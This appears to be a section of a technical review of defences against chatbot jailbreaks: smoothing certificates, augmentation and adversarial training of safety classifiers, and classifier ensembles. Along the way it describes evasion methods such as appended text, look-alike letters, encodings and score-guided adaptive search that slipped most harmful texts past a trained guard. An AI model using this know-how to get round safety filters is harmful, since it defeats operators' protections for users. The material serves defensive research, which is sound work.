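SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots from 2023, randomly changes some of the characters in several copies of a prompt, has the chatbot answer each copy, and follows the majority. Its original certificate assumes that an attack string always stops working once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two chatbots with 7 billion parameters and found that it fails. On Llama 2, the success rate of one automated attack fell gradually with the number of changed characters:

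success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve levels off at 1.3% and never reaches zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε after k or more changes. The chance that one altered copy is safe is then

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes fall in the attack string)

In their worked example, an operator accepts ε = 5%, which the curve reaches at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. At least six changes fall in the attack string about 97.5% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.975, or about 0.93. They recommend ten copies for a 95% chance that the majority is safe, but by their formula three copies would give about 98%.

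That calculation is too optimistic if some attacks survive changes much better than others. The 5% is an average over many attack prompts, but the formula treats it as the chance for each copy of every prompt. Suppose 5% of attack prompts survive almost any change and the rest survive none. The average is the same, but extra copies don't help stop the prompts that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their framework assumes fairly independent effects. In their own tests, PAIR, which rewrites a request in persuasive language, survived character changes better than attacks with nonsense strings did.

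This certificate also differs from the ones above because its ε comes from measurements of known attacks. A new attack can invalidate the guarantee, whereas randomized deletion covers every edit within the radius, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. The result is better read as a forecast for attacks like those in the test.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, again guarantee protection against all attacks within a radius. They hide random tokens in the user's message, but not in the operator's instructions, and take a vote across the masked versions. They also train the model to judge incomplete messages. On Llama 3, the success rate of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. A defence that alters characters kept 74.3%.

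These are good test results, but the condition that Cheng and colleagues print for the certified radius is too lenient. It is

(share of votes for the winner) − (share for the runner-up) > 1 − 2P

where P is the chance that a copy shows none of the tokens that the attacker replaced. Imagine a classifier that calls every text harmful unless it sees the word "zebra". It shows 10 tokens of a 100-token message in each copy, and the vote is unanimous. If the sender replaces 20 tokens with "zebra", P is about 0.095. The condition holds, since 1 is more than 0.81, so the method certifies the verdict. Yet about 90% of the copies now contain "zebra" and vote "harmless". The right-hand side should be 2 − 2P, which gives a radius of six tokens in this example. An operator who wants the certificate as well as the test results would have to recalculate the radii.

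### Guarantees about the final layer

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) look for guarantees inside the classifier, using the list of numbers that represents the whole text just before the final layer. Each list can be treated as a point in space. They took the points for 10,000 harmful texts, drew a box around them, and calculated the lowest score that the final layer gives anywhere in the box. If this score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every text whose point falls in the box.

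The calculation is easy because the final layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. A higher sum always means a higher score, so the program can choose the worst value for each number separately. Suppose a toy classifier computes the sum 2x − y from two numbers, x and y, and two harmful texts have the points (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. The smallest upright box around them also contains (1, 4), which has a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. The box fails the check even though the classifier catches both texts and perhaps no real text has the point (1, 4). Kezins and colleagues rotate the boxes to fit the points more closely, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

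They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box failed for all three, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. However, some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so the classifiers missed them. Any box that contains a missed text must fail, so the result mainly confirms that the classifiers miss some harmful texts, which an ordinary test would also have found.

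They also replaced the boxes with smooth probability distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The table compares this with the share of 100 other harmful texts that each classifier caught:

| Classifier | Share of the distribution above the threshold | Harmful test texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |
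| BERT | 55% | 86% |

The two measures rank the classifiers differently. Llama caught every harmful text in the test but has a lower guarantee than GPT-2. The distributions only approximate where harmful texts lie, so I would trust the test more than the guarantee as a guide to ordinary traffic. With a much lower threshold, BERT's guarantee rises from 55% to 100%, but its accuracy figures imply that it then flags 59 of 100 harmless texts.

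None of these guarantees covers an altered spelling or an added paragraph. Kezins and colleagues state that they check only the final layer. An edit changes the text before it reaches the tokenizer and earlier layers, so it can move the text's representation outside the region they checked.

### When the assumptions don't hold

Pratap and colleagues tested what happens when an attack doesn't fit a certificate's assumptions. They took some of their 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and wrote the others themselves. Most were fluent requests that used role-play or invented scenarios, with no odd string at the end that a defence could erase or break. The audit covered all six defences and six chatbots with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and produced 13,800 records.

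An average of 13.33% of the single-message attacks succeeded without a defence, compared with 13.16% with Erase-and-Check and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt made no difference to the success rate. Both theorems apply only to attacks with a removable or fragile part, so these results don't contradict them, but they gave no protection against these prompts.

The audit's smaller differences are less reliable. Under SmoothLLM, the attack success rate against Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defence weakened the model. They give a p-value of about 0.03, but the audit makes 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so chance alone would produce about one result like this. The success rate against DeepSeek-R1 also rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a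 chatbot more likely to answer the ones it passes, so this rise probably reflects random variation or a quirk of the test setup.

Checking the arithmetic before deployment is useful for any defence that relies on votes. With the common two-sided 95% confidence limit, five unanimous votes show only that the true share is above 47.8%, which could still be a minority. Six show that it is above 54.1%, which is enough to establish a majority. A system that takes three or five votes may still block some attacks, but it can't certify a verdict at this level of confidence.

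An operator can use stored messages to test the main assumption of an edit-distance certificate, which is that senders make only a few edits. Reviewers write out the plain version of each altered message they find, and a program counts the word edits between the two after normalization. If the classifier's typical radius is six word edits and most of the altered messages are 20 or more edits from their plain versions, the certificate covers few of the alterations senders make.

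## Data augmentation and adversarial training

Certificates cover only a few edits. A developer can also train the classifier on altered text, so that it learns to treat "parsel" much like "parcel". This doesn't guarantee that the classifier will resist an attack, but it doesn't slow the classifier down, because all the extra work happens before deployment.

Developers can produce the altered text in two ways. In data augmentation, a program changes training texts by fixed rules, such as swapping two letters in every tenth word, and keeps their original labels. In adversarial training, the changes come from attacks on the classifier itself:

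1. Train the classifier on the current examples.
2. Search for altered versions of the training texts that it misjudges.
3. Add those versions to the examples, with the correct labels.
4. Return to step 1.

Data augmentation reduces the classifier's average error over the allowed alterations, while adversarial training reduces its error on the worst alteration that a search can find. If the classifier already catches "par cel" but misses "parsel", augmentation keeps adding examples of both, and adversarial training adds more examples like "parsel".

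The search takes a lot of computation. If it tries 100 versions of each text, every round requires about 100 extra passes through the model per text. It also finds only the alterations that the attack program can make. In the AdaptDel tests described above, adversarial training gave a classifier of film reviews almost no protection against an attack that replaces words.

### HaloGuard's altered examples

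*HaloGuard 1.0* describes Astroware's pool of source texts, which contains 623,336 plain records and 210,396 with rule-based changes. The changes include Base64, simple ciphers, odd spacing and punctuation, look-alike letters, unusual capitals and reversed text. Astroware applied them to both harmful and harmless texts.

To see why both sides matter, suppose that a share h of the training texts is harmful. A program puts a share a of the harmful texts and a share b of the harmless ones into Base64. The chance that a Base64 text in the training data is harmful is then

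P(harmful | Base64) = h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

If half the training texts are harmful and the augmentation program encodes a fifth of those in Base64 but none of the harmless ones, every encoded text is harmful. The classifier can then label every encoded example correctly by flagging Base64, without learning to decode it. If the program also encodes a fifth of the harmless texts, the chance that an encoded text is harmful falls to 50%, the same as for plain text, and the format no longer predicts the label.

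An early version of Astroware's training data included translations of only the harmful texts. The resulting classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The guard that Yang and colleagues trained on harmful encoded prompts may have learned a similar shortcut.

Astroware then translated harmless texts as well. On its multilingual test, the 0.8B model now has a false alarm rate of 22.5% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, almost the same as for English. The rate is still 62.7% for Southeast Asian languages, nearly as high as for Indian languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to the low share of harmful examples in those two groups (30.1% and 28.7%, compared with 45.4% in English). But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), so this explanation doesn't fit the data. The base model may be weaker in some of these languages.

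Balanced augmentation can still let harmful messages through if the classifier can't learn to read an encoding. Its best estimate of the chance that an encoded text is harmful is then the share of harmful texts among the encoded training examples. That share is 35% in HaloGuard's training data as a whole, and a score of 0.35 would let unreadable messages pass at a threshold of 0.5. Astroware says it aims only to make common disguises familiar to the model, not to teach it to decode arbitrary text.

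The published results don't isolate the effect of the augmentation. Astroware reports no comparison model trained without the altered records and no separate miss rate for altered text. HaloGuard's good scores on ordinary benchmarks could come from its paired prompts, its base model or the amount of data. The altered records aren't tagged in the final data set, which makes the comparison harder to run later.

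Astroware avoided a common testing error by keeping each text, its harmless twin and all their altered and translated versions together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, "You have won a parcel" could appear in the training data and "You have won a parsel" in the test data, and a good result might only show that the classifier had memorized the sentence.

### Random token splits

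Augmentation can also vary how the tokenizer splits a text without changing the text. One of the idea's two main origins is Kudo's subword regularization, from the same 2018 paper as Unigram. It picks a split at random, choosing more probable splits more often. Of the three splits of "aparcel" considered earlier, it would choose "a" and "parcel" 99.4% of the time. Kudo therefore lets developers flatten the probabilities, for example by taking their square roots, which lowers this figure to about 90%.

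BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2020, does something similar for byte-pair encoding by randomly skipping merges. With the merge list from the earlier example, the tokenizer normally builds "parcel" in five merges. If it skips the last one, the model receives "par" and "cel", and if it skips "p + ar", the model receives "p", "ar" and "cel". Over many examples, the model can learn that all these sequences mean the same thing.

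Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested whether such training protects a model from unusual splits. They used word puzzles, such as choosing which of four words contains the most b's. Their attack left the letters unchanged and searched for the split of each question that most favoured a wrong answer. They tested a 50-million-parameter language model that they trained from scratch and several existing models, including a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

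| Model | Training | Accuracy with the usual split | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | Usual splits | 94% | 6.1% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Random splits in fine-tuning | 94–96% | 69.6% |
| 50 million | Usual splits | 62% | 7% |
| 50 million | Random splits in fine-tuning | 74% | 43% |
| 50 million | Random splits throughout | 86% | 71% |

The two models solved different sets of puzzles, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Fine-tuning used random splits from a method that chooses evenly among all splits with a given number of extra cuts. For the last row, the first stage of training also used random splits, but from a simpler method that favours some splits over others. BPE-dropout also helped, but it strongly favours some splits and is hard to adjust. For one sentence, skipping 10% of merges produced 0.75 extra cuts on average, and skipping 50% produced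 22.4.

These are large gains, and the 50-million-parameter model is in the size range of a small safety classifier. But the puzzles suit the method unusually well, because breaking words into smaller pieces shows the model which letters they contain. The attack also requires setting the token IDs directly, which someone typing into a website can't do.

For a safety classifier, it matters more whether random splits also help with misspelled text. Steger and colleagues tested the 50-million-parameter model on the altered questions from *TokSuite*. Using random splits in the first stage of training raised its accuracy on questions with keyboard typos from 29% to 41%, but lowered it on contractions from 59% to 41%. Judging by the exact figures, each group had only 41 questions, so these changes amount to five more correct answers on typos and seven fewer on contractions. Overall accuracy fell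 from 37.5% to 36.2%. This is very little evidence that random splits protect against misspellings, although the study by Chai and colleagues mentioned earlier found that training on varied splits helped with typos.

The harm to performance depends on when training introduces the random splits. Using them from the start raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 29.8 to 53.1. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that a model treats as equally likely to come next, so lower is better. Accuracy on simple science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. Part of this decline occurred because the model also learned to produce odd splits, which a classifier never has to do. Using random splits only in fine-tuning, a later stage that needs much less compute, didn't reduce the Llama model's accuracy on normally split puzzles.

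Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a different token split can change the output of a simplified model. The limit grows with √k, where k is the number of changed tokens, so four times as many changes at most double it. It also depends on the model's weights, but there is no proof that random splits make those weights safer. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and none of the experiments used a safety classifier.

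### Appended text

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studies text that makes a guard pass a harmful request when added to the end of the request. The main tests used Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard. Kanwat trained it on 5,000 texts, each in its original form and with two different additions, plus 1,250 harmless texts with similar formatting. This counts as augmentation because the additions came from a fixed set of forms.

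The training doesn't use simple "harmful" and "harmless" labels. It teaches the guard to score a text at least as high as the original guard scores its most harmful part:

target score = max(score of the whole text, highest score of any part)

Suppose the original guard scores "You have won a parcel" at 0.83 and "The weather is nice today" at 0.02, but scores the two together at only 0.10. The target for the combined text is 0.83. This addresses the dilution problem described earlier, and the guard still needs only one pass to score a text.

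Kanwat tested the guard on kinds of appended text that had been held out of training. The share of attacked inputs that got past the guard fell from 75.0% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another. These figures cover only requests that the guard flags when nothing is appended. Shieldstral caught only 47% of unmodified harmful texts, and the training barely changed this figure.

The false alarm rate on ordinary harmless texts didn't rise either: it went from 5.9% to between 5.2% and 5.3%. The cost appeared in harmless texts that contained harmless additions of the same kind, and it was much larger for two smaller guards:

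| Guard | Attacked inputs passed, before and after training | Harmless texts with harmless additions flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, 3 billion | 75.0%, then 0.8–1.6% | 0.2%, then 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 82.0%, then 2.5% | 2.4%, then 22.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 9.5%, then 0.0% | 10.5%, then 25.9% |

The results for the smaller guards come from one training run each, and the test reused some wording from the training examples. Kanwat doesn't know why the extra false alarms were so much more common. Their practical importance depends on how often innocent messages resemble the attack. If 1,000 out of 100,000 messages were innocent but resembled it, the trained Llama Guard would flag 225 of them instead of 24. If 1 message in 1,000 were harmful, those 225 false alarms would outnumber the 100 harmful messages.

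Kanwat also trained Shieldstral on the same kinds of examples with simple labels. The paper calls this "naive adversarial training", although the examples again came from fixed rules. This version let through only about 1% of attacked inputs and caught 83–85% of plain harmful texts, but it had a false alarm rate of 13–15%. It also flagged only about 8% of texts in which the harmful part followed a harmless beginning, while the version with the maximum rule flagged all of them. The simple labels had apparently taught it to ignore added text. A developer who tested only the original attack would have missed this new weakness.

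### Alterations missing from the training data

The argument for training on altered examples is that a classifier learns something general from them, such as to ignore odd formatting. If so, it should also handle alterations it has never seen. Researchers can test this by leaving one kind of alteration out of training and then measuring the miss rate on that kind.

Kanwat's held-out texts passed this test, but they were all still added at the end of a request. Disguised words seem to be harder. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter guard for Russian and English on eight kinds of altered text, both harmful and harmless. They tested it on eight kinds, three of which weren't in the training data.

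Two of the three variations were text entirely in lowercase and text entirely in capitals. Both were similar to text in the training data, which already included random capitals, and the miss rate was at most 13.6% on each. The third was an informal rewriting of the message, which had a miss rate of 30.7%, compared with 4.1% for the same requests in plain form.

An accident during development shows how narrowly a guard can learn an alteration. One alteration imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so that "посылка" ("parcel") becomes "gjcskrf". The training program turned five Russian letters into punctuation marks, as a real keyboard does, but the test program left them unchanged. The word "хлеб" ("bread") would be "[kt," in training and "хktб" in the test. The guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test version. After Oblakov and colleagues made the two programs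 match and rebalanced the altered examples, it missed 12.5%. Because they made both changes, the five letters may not account for the whole difference.

Other tests give much better results, but they are easier. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) looks for prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained it on three of four attack families at a time, and it still caught 99.98% of the fourth on average. However, all four families have the same goal, so training on three can help a detector a lot with the fourth. The detector also raised no false alarms, but each test had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false alarm rate could still be up to about 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000 harmless messages.

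*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts parts of a large chatbot's attention mechanism. Trained with plain requests as the only harmful examples, the defence made the chatbot reject 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. The defence hardly needed the jailbreak examples, probably because the chatbot could already understand most of the attacks. A small classifier has far less of the knowledge needed to understand them.

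There is some evidence that small encoders can generalize to heavier versions of familiar alterations. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports tests of HateBERT on toxic text that a program disguised using several rules at once. Of the versions trained on a single level of difficulty, the one trained on texts with two disguises each did best across all levels, including texts with more than two. Training on plain and disguised text together generally worked better than training on either alone. Developers may therefore not need to include every combination of alterations in the training data, but these results don't show that the classifier can handle a rule it has never seen.

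### Attackers who respond to the training

Kanwat also tested the trained Shieldstral against an attacker who could see its score and try up to 300 versions of each text. This attacker got 47 of 50 harmful texts past the guard, down from all 50 before training. Only 4 of the 50 got past in a test that used a fixed catalogue of 654 kinds of addition. A developer who ran only the fixed test would have concluded that the guard stops 92% of attacks.

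Most of the successful texts exploited a gap in the training data. In 34 of the 47, the added text was in a position that only 162 of the 10,000 altered training examples covered. More examples with added text in that position might close the gap. Kanwat didn't retrain the guard on the texts that the search found, which would have been the next round of true adversarial training.

The rest of the weakness is harder to fix this way. In 26 of the 47 cases, the same search also succeeded with ordinary harmless text. The trained guard resisted this somewhat better than the original, which let 35 of 50 through. Marking the untrusted text with two special tokens that no message can contain reduced the main search's successes from 47 to 34, but that result comes from a single training run.

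The attacker's access to scores made a large difference. The first piece of ordinary text that the search tried, before it had received any scores, got past the original guard in 28% of cases and past the trained one in 6%. An operator who hides the scores and limits repeated attempts would therefore probably get more protection from the training than one would expect from the 47 out of 50. Less is known about the other guards. Oblakov and colleagues state that they tested no adaptive attacks on HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Astroware regularly adds new attacks to HaloGuard's training, but it hasn't yet published a measurement of whether successive versions become harder to evade.

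### Room in a small model

A classifier stores what it learns about altered text in the same parameters it uses to judge meaning, and experience with HiveTraceGuard-Pro suggests that this may become a problem. Over six rounds of added training data and one change of training objective, Oblakov and colleagues repeatedly found that catching more disguised harmful requests meant flagging more disguised harmless ones, or the reverse. The final version wrongly flagged 5.3% of a set of plain harmless requests and 13.9% of altered versions of them. Because the researchers used the same model size in all their experiments, they can't say whether a larger model or better data would remove the conflict.

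A model with 20 to 100 million parameters presumably has even less spare capacity. The 50-million-parameter model that learned to handle random splits is encouraging, but it only had to solve word puzzles. A safety classifier would have to recognize dozens of ways of disguising text while keeping its false alarm rate near 0.1%. None of the studies above tested a safety classifier with fewer than 100 million parameters.

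The nearest case is Baszta, a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, compared several base models before choosing one. They trained three of them with and without augmentation, which consisted of typos, missing accents, number-for-letter spellings and look-alike letters. The scores below are F1 on 520 prompts, most of them harmful requests written as instructions to a chatbot:

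| Base model | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Polish RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.269 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.158 | 0.211 |

The choice of base model mattered far more than the augmentation, which helped two models and slightly hurt the third. The test is rough because 97% of the prompts fall under crime and some other categories have very few examples. The results suggest that a model of this size can be trained with some augmentation without much harm, but the test wasn't designed to measure resistance to altered spelling, so it doesn't show how much protection the model gains.

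Normalization leaves the model with less to learn, because a single rule can turn every Cyrillic "а" in an English word back into a Latin one. Although Baszta was already trained with augmentation, adding a program that reversed common disguises before the model read the text raised its F1 on altered text by 6.9 percentage points and prevented about two thirds of the verdict changes that the disguises had caused. A developer of a very small classifier would do well to normalize whatever a program can reverse reliably and reserve altered training examples for misspellings and informal wording, which no simple rule can undo.

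## Ensembles of classifiers

A small classifier has limited room to learn every disguise, so an operator may do better with several classifiers that have different weaknesses. They can work together in three ways:

| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel ensemble | Several classifiers score the same text, and a rule combines their verdicts | The system blocks a message if either of two spam filters flags it |
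| Cascade | A small classifier scores every text and passes doubtful ones to a larger model | A filter sends any message that scores above 0.1 to a guard with 8 billion parameters |
| Layers | Separate classifiers check different points in the system | One filter checks the customer's question and another checks the chatbot's answer |

A parallel ensemble differs from the votes behind the certificates above, where a single classifier judges many altered copies of one text.

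### Combining the verdicts

Suppose that each classifier misses 10% of harmful texts under attack and flags 1% of harmless texts, and that their errors are independent. The combined rates then depend on the rule:

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% | 1% |
| Two classifiers, any flag blocks | 1% | 2% |
| Two classifiers, both must flag | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three classifiers, any flag blocks | 0.1% | 3% |
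| Three classifiers, majority vote | 2.8% | 0.03% |

An ensemble that blocks a message when any member flags it misses no more harmful messages than its best member, but it raises at least as many false alarms as its worst. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, adding a second classifier would increase false alarms from 999 to about 1,988. The second classifier would catch only nine more harmful messages, even if all 100 were altered. An operator could also reduce misses by lowering a single classifier's threshold until it flags 2% of harmless texts. A fair test of an ensemble therefore compares it with a single classifier at the same false alarm rate.

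The majority vote appears to improve both rates at once, but it depends on independence just as much as the other rules do.

### Why correlation decides the gain

Two classifiers often miss the same texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the classifiers always miss the same texts. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.6, the result is

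0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064

The pair misses 6.4% of the harmful texts, compared with the 1% expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. The second classifier catches only 36% of the texts the first one misses, rather than the expected 90%.

Correlation between false alarms has the opposite effect. If two classifiers each have a 1% false alarm rate and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, the combined rate is 1.4% instead of 2%, because they often flag the same innocent messages. Ideally, the two classifiers would raise the same false alarms but miss different harmful messages.

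The best measurements of shared errors come from a related problem, filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested such filters on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two chat models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company.

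Pairing one of those judges with a list of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. However, the rules' developers had tuned them on two of the three collections in the test, and the rules missed 53% of the actions in the third. The test also didn't include attackers who adapted to the filters, and anyone who knows the rules' patterns can avoid them.

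Yang's most useful finding for operators is that a classifier's own accuracy doesn't predict how much it improves an ensemble. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. Operators choosing a second classifier should therefore test it on the texts the first one misses.

### Which differences help

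Some harmful texts are hard for every classifier, and no choice of partner will change that. For altered text, though, the earlier sections suggest which differences should make two classifiers fail separately:

| Difference | Should help with | Unlikely to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram beside WordPiece or byte-pair encoding | Missing spaces, as in "aparcel" | Misspellings inside a word |
| A model that reads characters or bytes | Misspellings and odd spacing | Ciphers and long texts |
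| A model that reads a picture of the text | Invisible characters and look-alike letters | Visible misspellings and ciphers |
| A longer window | Text after the 512th token, and evidence split between windows | Dilution by filler |
| Different training data | Disguises that only one training set contains | Disguises that neither contains |
| A larger model | Common encodings and indirect wording | Codes that neither model can read |

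The oldest direct evidence comes from *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which compared 63 classifiers of news and film reviews. The study measured how often a text altered to fool one classifier also fooled another. The way the models split text affected this more than the type of network, the word representations or the number of layers. In one test on news, a different way of splitting text lowered the share of texts that fooled both models by 29 percentage points, while a different number of layers lowered it by 7. With another method of altering the texts, the reductions were 3 points and 1 point.

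Pairing a character-based model with BERT helped less than pairing one with an older word-based model. Of the altered texts that fooled one BERT-family model, about 40% also fooled another, and 33% fooled a character-based model. Yuan and colleagues altered texts only by swapping synonyms, which leaves every word correctly spelled. Character-based models should have a greater advantage when words are misspelled, but they didn't test misspellings.

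Adding a character-level model to an ensemble could take very little compute. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kushnerov and colleagues in which character-level models with 22,000 to 24,000 parameters were the most resistant to look-alike letters and altered spacing. These models are about a thousandth of the size of the smaller Prompt Guard 2. Such a model would add almost no delay, but it would probably classify complicated requests poorly.

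### One base model under several names

Classifiers from different companies can be built on related models. Hackett and colleagues list two ProtectAI detectors that are versions of DeBERTa-v3-base, and the first Prompt Guard comes from the multilingual version of the same model. Prompt Guard 2 and GLiGuard also belong to the DeBERTa family.

Classifiers normally keep the tokenizer of their base model, so those built on the same model split a word such as "parsel" into the same pieces. They also start with what that model learned about those pieces, which may be very little. If an operator combines three of these classifiers, all three may therefore miss the same word, although different training examples could teach one of them to recognize it.

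The sharing isn't complete, because the multilingual DeBERTa has a larger vocabulary than the English one and Meta modified the tokenizer for Prompt Guard 2. An operator can check the overlap by running a few hundred altered harmless words through each tokenizer and comparing the pieces. A detector from the company Vijil, which Hackett and colleagues list as a version of ModernBERT, would add a different tokenizer and a base model with a longer input window.

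### Do different kinds of classifier fail on the same texts?

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems under the same attacks. Five were general-purpose chat models, two were the specialized filters Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, and one was Jev, a judge from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for questions the developer writes.

The systems had quite different weaknesses. Adding one sentence made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, while the same sentence raised the share of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. This contrast is of limited use for choosing a pair, because Llama Guard 3 was classifying phishing emails and Prompt Guard 2 was detecting planted instructions, so the results include no email or instruction that one missed and the other caught.

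When Li and colleagues replaced letters in harmful requests with look-alikes, Jev still flagged every request it had flagged in plain form, while each of the five chat models missed some. Combining Jev with any of those models, and flagging whatever either one flagged, would have caught at least as many harmful requests as Jev alone. But Jev also flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the chat models, so the pair would have flagged at least 27% of them too.

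After translation into Chinese, each of these six systems missed 8% to 14% of the requests it had caught in English. Li and colleagues don't report how many requests any two systems both missed. If two systems each miss 10%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so similar miss rates don't show how much an ensemble would help.

### Security and usability

The false alarms of a bad partner can outweigh its catches. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested commercial filters, open classifiers and chat models on both attacks and harmless prompts. Their argument is that no filter can minimize harm, preserve useful answers and avoid false alarms and delay all at once. These are some of their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

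| Filter | Advanced jailbreaks | Harmless prompts from a public collection | Very long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.994 | 0.112 | 0.819 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.077 | 0.995 | 0.773 |
| Vijil | 0.851 | 0.980 | 0.451 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.986 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

Amazon's filter did very well on the jailbreaks but badly on this set of harmless prompts, and Microsoft's did the reverse. Blocking every prompt that either filter flags would keep Amazon's false alarms. Vijil's detector did worst on the long attacks even though its base model has a long window, so an operator can't assume that a classifier with a longer window will catch the long attacks that one with a shorter window misses.

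The last row weakens the paper's general claim, since Enkrypt AI's filter scored well on everything in the table. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the trade-off is strict only when an operator adjusts the threshold of a single classifier. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, and so can an ensemble whose members make different mistakes.

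The trade-off also includes delay. In the tests on attacks, the fastest filters took about 0.05 seconds per text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 8.6 seconds when asked to reason before its verdict. Classifiers can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one, but the operator pays for all of them.

### Measured ensembles

GuardNet is a rare example of an ensemble made entirely of small classifiers. It combines three BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, with about 47 million parameters in total. One network raises few false alarms, another is meant to miss as little as possible, and the third sorts texts into 15 classes. The system averages their probabilities and flags a text if the average exceeds 0.65. It takes about 50 milliseconds on a CPU.

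On a test of 50 texts, the ensemble had an F1 of 0.92, while the two members with published scores had 0.87 and 0.81. With so few texts, two or three verdicts could account for the lead over the better member. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the test may contain attack patterns from the training data. On 200 texts from a separate benchmark, the ensemble's AUROC was only 0.747. All three members use tokenizers based on the same multilingual BERT, so they probably share its weaknesses with altered words.

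Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger system against attackers who knew its defences. They put seven safeguards around a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, including a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes and several lightweight filters. With the guard alone, 3% of attacks succeeded. With all seven safeguards, 2% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The other six safeguards together let 57% of attacks through, more than the 47% expected from testing them separately.

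The full system raised false alarms on 83% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and the guard alone refused 26%. The refusals of the separate safeguards added up to only 60%. Some of the safeguards changed the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, so the combined system refused 23 of 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Classifiers that only score a text wouldn't interfere with each other in this way. Even so, operators should test the assembled system, because results for its parts can understate both misses and false alarms.

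### Layers on input and output

Input and output filters check different texts, so the output filter may catch the plain answer to an encoded request that the input filter missed. But the two can share a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If neither filter can process it, multiplying their miss rates for English greatly underestimates their combined miss rate for this text.

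McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, found that attackers could defeat a layered system by working through its safeguards one at a time.

Separate layers can also miss harm that only the whole exchange reveals, as in the earlier example of the weather forecast and Anna's birthday present. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had this weakness because one classifier checked the request and another checked only the answer. They are named after the constitution, a set of written rules that guides the creation of their training data. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

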